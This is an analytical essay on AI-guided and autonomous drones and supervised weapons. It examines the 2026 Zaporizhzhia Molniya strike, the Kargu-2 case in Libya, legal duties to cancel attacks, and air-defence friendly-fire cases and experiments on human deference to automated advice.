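Drones can also avoid radio jamming without autonomy. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and cannot be jammed by radio, so the pilot can watch until impact. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that his unit uses AI targeting at longer range, but the article reports that simpler fibre-optic drones still dominate the battlefield.

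### Who put the marker on the truck?

An attack in which a pilot marks the target looks the same from the ground as one in which software marks it. When a pilot marks a truck, a person has identified the target and the software only follows it. The pilot may be wrong about the truck, and the software may switch to a similar one beside it, but the software does not have to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Software that marks the target itself must make that distinction, and it can make all the recognition errors that detectors make in tests.

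In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. With some newer software, it is harder to tell whether the operator or the software selects the target. Mex said that his system had been trained to recognize cars and motorcycles, and that if he set a point from 2 or 3 km away during the approach, it would adjust to the car. If two cars were near that point, the software would in effect select which one to attack.

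Ukraine's defence ministry has described a longer-range system, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). An operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer finds the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, looks for military equipment, and puts a tracking marker on a target it recognises. The system is an autonomous weapon if nobody has to confirm the target.

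In practice, a person may often choose the target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* reports that the Hornet, an American loitering munition that Ukraine uses against supply trucks, highlights and ranks objects for an operator to approve. The ministry's rules also forbid fully autonomous attacks. The software's capabilities therefore do not show whether the software or an operator chose the truck in a particular strike.

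In a rare account from the field, Volkov says that trees confuse such software and that it sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so his operators double-check the targets it locks onto. Russian crews have begun painting zebra-like stripes on vehicles to defeat it.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It was one of a group of about six. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student,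 Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The claim that no pilot was involved comes from Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined debris from several Molniya drones that struck the city. They gave their findings to the New York Times, whose report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), is the main account of the attack. Each finding rules out some explanations but leaves others open.

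| What the investigators reported | What it indicates | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna on the drones and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering by radio | Flight to fixed coordinates, or control through a fibre-optic cable |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software | The drone could analyse video on board | Navigation by landmarks |
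| Stored images of the terrain | It followed landmarks along its route | Nothing much, but this concerns navigation only |
| Code showing the types of object it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks | It could pick its own target on arrival | Very little, if the code came from this drone |

The code is therefore the most important evidence. The Nvidia module by itself is weaker evidence than Bondar suggested in calling it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It costs only a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same computer in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. The company does not sell it in Russia but said that resellers offer it widely.

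It is less certain which drone the code came from. Kramer writes that the computer "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted and that officials could read it. A Norwegian news-agency account, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), says instead that Ukraine analysed computers from drones that had not exploded. The reporters saw two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Drones of the same type, used against the same city in the same weeks, probably ran similar software, but that inference rests on what officials on one side of the war say they read in the code.

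According to the investigators, people had made most of the important choices before the launch. Operators programmed the drone to fly to one petrol station, where it was to find a propane tank and dive at it. Somebody had trained its software to recognise such tanks, apparently in a simulator, since Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Russia had been testing these drones over the city since May. Local officers said that it aimed them at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why it had chosen those targets.

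There is no evidence in the published findings of a false positive, in which the software mistook a person or the wall for a propane tank. The drone may have crashed before the software recognised anything. The three people died because the drone could not fly round a building, which is a failure of navigation or control, so testing the detector on photographs of propane tanks would not have predicted these deaths.

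A perfect flight would not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station can become a military objective, for example if it fuels army vehicles, but Ukrainian officials describe the stations as civilian objects. If they are right, the drone was sent to destroy an object that the rule of distinction protects, and better recognition would only have made it more likely to succeed. The decisive failure in that case was the earlier choice of the station and the target profile. Even if the station was a lawful target, whoever planned the attack had to take precautions for the people nearby, because an exploding propane tank can kill well beyond the pumps.

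The attack was also less clearly autonomous than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests. One could argue that the tanks at a single named petrol station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive, and that the software only chose the aim point. According to Kramer, though, the drone chose the exact target, and nobody could watch or stop it. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the apartment building, or the people below it, in time to turn away. But the pilot would also have had to want to spare them, unlike the crews who chased civilians in Kherson.

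Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, made the broader claim that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The narrower claim is safer because nobody knows how many earlier attacks left no readable computer behind.

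### Libya in 2020 and the "Terminator" test

For several years the best-known case was in Libya. In March 2020 forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began to push back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

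The panel did not establish that a robot had killed people on its own, although newspapers around the world read its report as saying that one had done so for the first time. The panel did not give the date, place and victim of any individual Kargu-2 attack, or show whether an operator had chosen the target. "Programmed to attack" without a connection could describe how a weapon was set on the day or only what it could do. The same sentence also covered ordinary armed drones and other loitering munitions, so readers can't tell which weapon hit whom. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an interest in saying so, but the panel had published nothing that refuted it.

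Even if the weapon did select its targets, the report contains no evidence of a mistake. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets. The question would be whether any of them tried to surrender to a machine that could not recognise the attempt, which the report does not address.

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked without anyone watching. People later flew other drones over the area and, by Kokhanovskyy's account, found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

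UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called his statements the only evidence of soldiers killed in this way, and Kyiv has not confirmed them. He is well informed because he is describing his own industry's work, but he also has an interest in how that work is seen. The victims were also counted from the air after the attack, a method that misidentified a wedding party as a group of extremists in Deh Bala in 2008.

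Kokhanovskyy described the drones' target profile by saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". If that is literally true, the drones did not distinguish civilians from military targets at all, and only the judgement of whoever drew the search area protected civilians.

Ukraine has since tested another such weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but was not yet mass-producing it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). His interview is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim because he was admitting to tests of a kind of weapon that his former ministry's rules forbid in operation. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those strikes.

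### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

No one can calculate an error rate for autonomous weapons, because no figures exist for in how many attacks software chose the target, or in how many of those it chose wrongly.

A defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source did not say how often an operator approved the target, which leaves the software's error rate very uncertain. Ten hits on civilian vehicles, for example, would mean an error rate of 10 per cent if software alone chose the target in 100 attacks, but 0.2 per cent if it did so in 5,000.

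Mistakes are also hard to count, because autonomous weapons leave little evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feed for investigators. The UN's case against Russian pilots in Kherson relied heavily on footage that the pilots' own side had posted, and a drone that transmits no video gives its owners no such footage to post. The explosion usually destroys the onboard computer too. The computers that survive come largely from drones that failed to detonate, which may not be typical of the ones that worked. Even an intact computer may show only that the weapon was able to choose a target, as with the Kargu-2, and not whether it did so on that flight.

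This makes accusations easy to invent and easy to deny. In July 2026 a Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, told the state broadcaster's news site that Hornets let software choose their targets and might hit a bus full of children. The article, Feshchuk (2026), *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, went further and stated that Hornets do aim at civilian buses. It cited no wreckage, code or record of a particular strike, and outsiders cannot check either claim.

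Even a full count would not give a fair comparison with piloted drones, because commanders send the two on different missions. Software-guided drones are most useful where jamming is heavy or the distance is long, such as on military supply roads, while pilots are more useful where targets are mixed with civilians or hard to recognise. In the invented figures below, the autonomous weapon makes twice as many mistakes as the piloted one in both places.

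| | Attacks on a supply road | Wrong targets there | Attacks in a town | Wrong targets there | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 9.1% |
| Autonomous weapon | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 3.8% |

The autonomous weapon appears more than twice as accurate overall only because it flew mostly where there were few civilians to hit. If an army published only the last column, the figures would be true, but a commander who relied on them to send the weapon into the town would double the number of mistakes there.

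## What can change between the last human check and the impact?

A target can be lawful when a person checks it and protected when the weapon arrives, because a fighter has surrendered or a vehicle has changed hands. The error rates discussed so far count only targets that were wrong from the start. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only during that use. A person's status can change "within seconds", for instance when a soldier is badly wounded.

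Sometimes the target stays lawful but a civilian walks up to it. The duty of distinction still permits the attack, but the expected civilian harm may now be excessive.

### From one second to an hour

Clausen's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb* describes a Predator crew firing a Hellfire missile at an armoured vehicle approaching Iraqi and coalition troops. After the launch, a crew member called out "25 seconds", presumably the missile's flight time.

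The crew can still act during those seconds. A Hellfire homes in on a laser spot. Thompson, who also writes for the US Air Force, describes the sensor operator keeping the laser's crosshairs on the target after launch. If the crew moves the spot, the missile follows it, a manoeuvre known as "shifting cold". In September 2015 a motorcycle approached an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, in Syria, after a drone had released its weapon. According to the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*, the crew diverted the weapon to an empty field nearby. Shifting cold requires an empty place within reach and enough time for the weapon to turn, and the satellite delay takes up a second or two of that time.

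The pilot of a small explosive drone watches its video until it hits. The only gap between the pilot's last check and the impact is the delay on the video link, usually a fraction of a second, so the pilot can steer the drone away almost until the end.

If the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, the drone flies on unwatched under terminal guidance. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 steers the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, 500 metres takes 18 seconds. That is shorter than the Hellfire's flight, but nobody can divert the drone from its target. The Ukrainian pilot Mex described setting a point from 2 or 3 km away, which at the same speed could leave the drone unwatched for one to two minutes.

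A loitering munition can search for much longer. The one that hit the imagined pickup had been flying for forty minutes. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, expects strike drones to loiter along long, lightly guarded stretches of Russian supply routes. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine has people choose the targets for attacks deep behind the front because the drones spend hours over civilian areas.

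### The chance that somebody arrives

A simple formula shows how much these intervals matter. Suppose that the danger area, the ground on which the explosion could kill or injure, is empty of civilians at the last check. Civilians then enter it at an average rate of λ per minute. In a very short slice of time Δt, the chance that nobody enters is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying the chances for all the slices in t minutes gives e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one arrival is

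P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If one civilian enters every 20 minutes on average, λ is 0.05 per minute. The chance that at least one civilian enters is then about 2.5 per cent in 30 seconds, 39 per cent in 10 minutes and 95 per cent in an hour.

| Weapon | Time from last check to impact | Chance of an arrival | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone flown to impact | Up to 1 second | 0.1% | Yes, almost to the end |
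| Missile from a piloted drone | 25 seconds from launch | 2% | Yes, for part of the flight |
| Drone that loses its link 500 m out | 18 seconds | 1.5% | No |
| Drone that loses its link 2 to 3 km out | 72 to 108 seconds | 6 to 9% | No |
| Loitering munition without a link | 60 minutes | 95% | No |

The formula assumes that civilians arrive independently and at a constant rate, but families and bus passengers arrive together. If the same number of people came in groups of five, one group would arrive every 100 minutes on average. The chance of any arrival within an hour would fall to 45 per cent, but each arrival would put five people in danger. The rate also changes with the time of day and the fighting. Streets fill when a market opens or prayers end, people may hide when they hear a drone, and rescuers run towards an explosion.

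The formula also counts people who arrive and leave again. If every passer-by crosses the danger area in two minutes, only those who entered in the last two minutes are still there at impact. The chance that somebody is there is then about 9.5 per cent, whether the weapon flies for ten minutes or an hour. It approaches 95 per cent only if people stay, as a displaced family might in an empty farmhouse. In one respect, the last row could also understate the risk from the loitering munition, because it assumes that somebody checked the place it eventually hits. In a real search, nobody may have looked there.

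US military records suggest that civilians can come into danger even in the short time between a weapon's release and its impact. CENTCOM's *November 9* (2016), a release from the American command for the Middle East, lists 24 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that may have killed 64 civilians. In 13 of them, people entered the target area after the aircraft had released its weapon, and those strikes account for 24 of the deaths. An earlier release, CENTCOM's *April 22* (2016), describes nine strikes. In four of them, civilians arrived while the weapons were in flight, and in a fifth, the target vehicle pulled off the road next to a building where two civilians were standing. In the worst such case, in July 2016, a vehicle under attack slowed down in a populated area after the weapon's release and the strike killed 15 civilians, according to CENTCOM.

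These releases cover only strikes that harmed civilians, so they can't be used to work out how often people arrive after a weapon is released. They also don't identify which strikes were carried out by drones. A late arrival is a convenient explanation for the attacker, and a person who steps out of a doorway may have been inside the building all along. Oakford (2016), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, questions one of the 13 cases, a strike in Raqqa on 1 April 2016. Local reports placed it beside a mosque, on a narrow street, after Friday prayers. A military spokesman said that civilians had appeared after the weapon was released and that there had been no opportunity to divert it. Even if that is true, anybody who knew the time of prayers could have expected people there.

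### The duty to cancel when nobody is watching

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must call off a strike once it becomes apparent that it would hit a civilian target or do excessive harm to civilians. Even someone watching the target can see the danger too late to do so. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. At least ten civilians died. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the pilot saw the train with less than a second to go. A German researcher, Ekkehard Wenz, disputed the playback speed of NATO's video and calculated that the pilot had more time to react.

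The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by a committee at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), found that even on Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. The aircraft then circled back and dropped a second bomb at the other end of the bridge. By then the crew knew about the train and had had more time to think. The committee was divided over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but it still recommended no investigation.

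According to an ICRC paper on autonomy, a person can stop a weapon in time only if they understand the situation, have enough time to act, and have a means of intervening, such as a radio link. Jamming can cut off both the operator's view of the situation and the means of stopping the weapon. Read literally, Article 57(2)(b) then requires nothing more of the soldier, because nothing new can become apparent without that view. This reading would give armies an incentive to choose weapons that nobody can monitor.

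The ICRC avoids this result by treating activation as the start of the attack. In its view, the person who switches the weapon on must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. Using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse the attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same road and let its pilot watch until impact, the law may require the commander to use it.

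The word "may" matters because the alternative could be worse. If the only other way to stop a mortar team is to shell the road, a munition that searches for one vehicle could be the more careful choice. Article 36 states the duty more strictly, writing that an attacker must be in a position to assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. If attackers had to keep that ability until impact, they could not use ordinary artillery, and no army accepts that restriction. The duty makes more sense as a requirement to keep checking for as long as the available means allow.

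Suppose that ten minutes after the launch, the soldier hears on the radio that refugees have turned onto the road. It is now apparent that the attack may hit civilians, but he can't recall the munition. It would be hard to blame him for failing to stop it. An investigator would have to ask whether he should have launched a weapon he couldn't recall, given what he knew about refugees in the district.

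### What could replace a person watching?

Governments are discussing limits that would apply before launch and reduce different parts of the risk. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the expert group in Geneva, says that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The draft is provisional, and the group had not decided whether it would become a binding treaty.

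A time limit works best against changes that last, such as a truck returning to its civilian owner or a family moving into a house. It does little about passers-by, who are as likely to be present after ten minutes as after an hour. The limit also has to be very short in a busy place. If a civilian arrives to stay every 20 minutes on average, the weapon would have to strike within about one minute to keep the chance of an arrival below 5 per cent. If a civilian arrives only once a day on average, the risk over a full hour is about 4 per cent. Choosing an empty place therefore reduces the risk more than shortening the search in a crowded one.

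A smaller search area reduces the number of civilian objects that the software can mistake for a target. Suppose the hypothetical detector, which wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, examines ten of them per square kilometre per hour. If it searches 4 square kilometres for an hour and meets no real target, it examines 40 civilian vehicles and has about a 55 per cent chance of attacking one. If it searches 1 square kilometre for 15 minutes, it examines two or three, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A commander can also check a small area more easily beforehand, but limiting the area does not protect a farmer whose only road runs through it.

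Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, avoids most problems caused by changes of use. A tank is still military after its crew goes home, but the ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack soldiers' utility trucks could hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The restriction doesn't protect a child standing beside the tank or a crewman surrendering in front of it. In March 2026 the ICRC warned that the constraints that have mostly kept autonomous weapons to such targets, and away from civilians, were loosening.

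Requiring drones to self-destruct when they lose their link would prevent them from attacking unwatched afterwards, but an enemy could then defeat every drone simply by jamming it. For a drone that loses its link 500 metres from a marked target, the rule would remove only 18 seconds of unwatched flight. A loitering munition that searches for an hour poses a much larger risk, but the rule would not affect one that flies without a link from the start. That munition needs a timer instead, to stop it from searching past its limit or lying armed in a field like a mine. A similar requirement dates from 1907, when, the ICRC notes, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them, within an hour at most for drifting mines.

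The Geneva draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism. A weapon that nobody can stop could therefore meet that requirement by destroying itself after a set time. The ICRC wants people to be able to intervene wherever feasible, and accepts self-destruction only where they can't.

Onboard checks come closest to replacing the watcher. Just before the dive, the software could look for people in the danger area and break off the attack if it found any. If people who arrived stayed in the area and the software detected 90 per cent of them, the chance that at least one person arrived unnoticed during an hour's search would fall from 95 to about 26 per cent. But the software would miss people under a roof or inside a vehicle, and would often miss whole groups at once. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states seem to agree that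 the law lets people use autonomous functions to help carry out their duties, within limits. In the ICRC's view, having such a feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

### Shells and cruise missiles

Armies have long used weapons they can't call back. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and a cruise missile flying at 800 km/h needs an hour to reach a target 800 km away. Some newer cruise missiles accept new instructions in flight, but many do not. Peter Lee, who studies drone crews at the University of Portsmouth, points out in a FlaglerLive article that satellite-guided bombs can only hit coordinates and cannot "see" or avoid civilians. By the arrival formula, an hour of flight by a cruise missile is as dangerous as an hour of flight by a loitering munition.

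The cruise missile, however, flies to a point a person has chosen. If that point is an ammunition depot, planners can study it for weeks, learn when the workers go home, and time the missile to arrive at three in the morning. The building will still be a depot then. Planners using a munition that searches for its target would need to know as much about every place in the search area and every vehicle that might match the target profile.

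The searching munition could still do better if a delivery driver stops at the depot at three in the morning. The cruise missile will hit the depot anyway, while a munition with a working onboard check might turn away. Neither a cruise missile nor a shell is much use against the pickup on the dirt road, because the truck will probably have moved before the weapon lands. The commander can realistically send a drone whose operator can watch the truck, launch a munition that searches, or let the truck go.

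## Can a supervisor catch the machine's mistakes in time?

A commander who sends a munition to search for the pickup can have a soldier watch over the radio link and stop it. In the supervised attack on the truck, that soldier had a still picture, a warning and ten seconds. If the software has taken irrigation pipe for a mortar, only his veto can save the farmer. To use it well, he needs:

- time to look, think and press "stop" before the munition hits;
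- information that the software lacks, such as a report that farmers are laying pipe along this road;
- authority to stop the attack on his own judgement, and a control that does what he expects;
- willingness to disagree with a machine that has usually been right.

A supervisor needs both time and information, and having more of one does not make up for lacking the other. With a full minute but no new information, a soldier would only look at the same misleading picture for longer.

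Most of the evidence from war comes from air defence, where people have supervised automatic weapons for decades. Several of the worst mistakes were attacks on friendly aircraft. Shooting down an ally does not breach the duty of distinction, which protects civilians, but the supervisor has to notice in time that a target is mislabelled, whether it is an ally or a civilian.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

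The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it a supervised weapon. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the army psychologist John Hawley, the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies, where misclassifications are much more likely.

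In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the pilot began his descent, the jet's flight path matched the criteria that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them on their radar screen. They sent it an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. They received no answer and launched.

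The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

The crew also knew little beyond what the computer showed them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The lack of an IFF reply could not distinguish the jet from an enemy missile, which would not have replied either. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where in the wider area.

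The army had not trained the crew to doubt the symbol. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they trained more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It listed those rules among the causes, along with the training, the planning of the jet's route and the computer's very broad criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

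Commanders then wanted a second look before Patriot could fire, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could launch until somebody returned them to ready. In Hawley's account, this safeguard failed after electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

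That officer had the authority to stop the attack, but he did not understand what his own order would do. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an army board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight. He thinks both crews did what the army had trained them to do, and that the army had trusted the automation naively. The army had also cut its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, although Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper.

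Like the detector in the imagined town, the Patriot crews had to pick out a few real targets among many other objects. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. If Patriot had recognised all nine attacks and wrongly flagged only one sortie in 1,000, 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false.

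For an individual crew, though, alarms of any kind are rare. An American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers this unrealistic to expect of anyone. The army has long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this often meant little more than somebody sitting at the console.

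### Vincennes and Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis air-defence system, a network of radars and computers, had tracked the airliner largely correctly, but the crew misread the data. As the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported, the plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The captain fired two missiles when the plane was nine miles away.

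The misreading persisted after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first official account with the inquiry's findings. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the public that the plane was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing, at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor.

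A rule of always doubting the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have protected Flight 655, where the computer's figures were correct and the crew did not believe them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. According to the paper, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. That goes further than the press accounts of the inquiry, in which Aegis had correct data on the plane's height, speed and course.

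Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) objects to blaming crews alone, and traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to how the military buys and develops its software. The Pentagon's response to the Vincennes accident gives this some support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it disciplined nobody but planned to change the displays that showed crews critical information about approaching aircraft. Display design matters because sailors under fire can misread information even when the computer's data are correct.

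A more recent case shows how hard it can be to stop a mistaken attack even after other people recognize the mistake. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s for Houthi cruise missiles as they came in to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It shot one down, and its second missile passed a plane's length or two behind the other. Both men in the jet that was hit ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was out. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and that word of a possible mistake spread in the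 minutes that followed but nobody gave an order.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They also found a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was supposed to recognise.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause, so it doesn't show whether automation contributed.

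### How readily do people give way to a machine?

Accident inquiries cannot show how often people accept bad advice, so researchers have tried to measure it in experiments.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission run with 135 people at a university and then with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each. Half were marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

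When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their initial answers were right 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent after a disagreement. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer in 65.1 per cent of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box, much like a warning on a tablet.

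The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They did not know that it was guessing, they never learned which answers were right, and those in the second experiment rated it as better at the task than themselves. The symbol was also no longer visible, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory of a brief glimpse. People who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task does not resemble real military identification and that soldiers might respond differently.

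Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, in seven or ten seconds, whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

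Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. On average, participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

The best evidence on people in military training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's shape. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials in these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3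 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Both groups made the opposite error far more often. They rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and the cadets did no better than the civilians. Some of these rejections may have come from confidence in their own first answer rather than distrust of AI. A supervisor who rejects a correct warning that a truck is civilian may kill the driver, while rejecting a correct warning that it is military means losing a target.

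The cadets' advantage might come from their training, but the academy also selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also not under fire and had not spent all night watching a screen. Even so, the result counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. The large gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants can't be taken at face value, because the two teams measured deference differently. One likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could look at the aircraft and check for themselves.

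The aircraft test also required every participant to give an answer, so it could not measure how often people fail to act, which is the error that matters most with a supervised weapon. The munition over the road attacks unless the soldier stops it, so a soldier who has looked away for ten seconds lets through the same attack as one who trusts the software completely.

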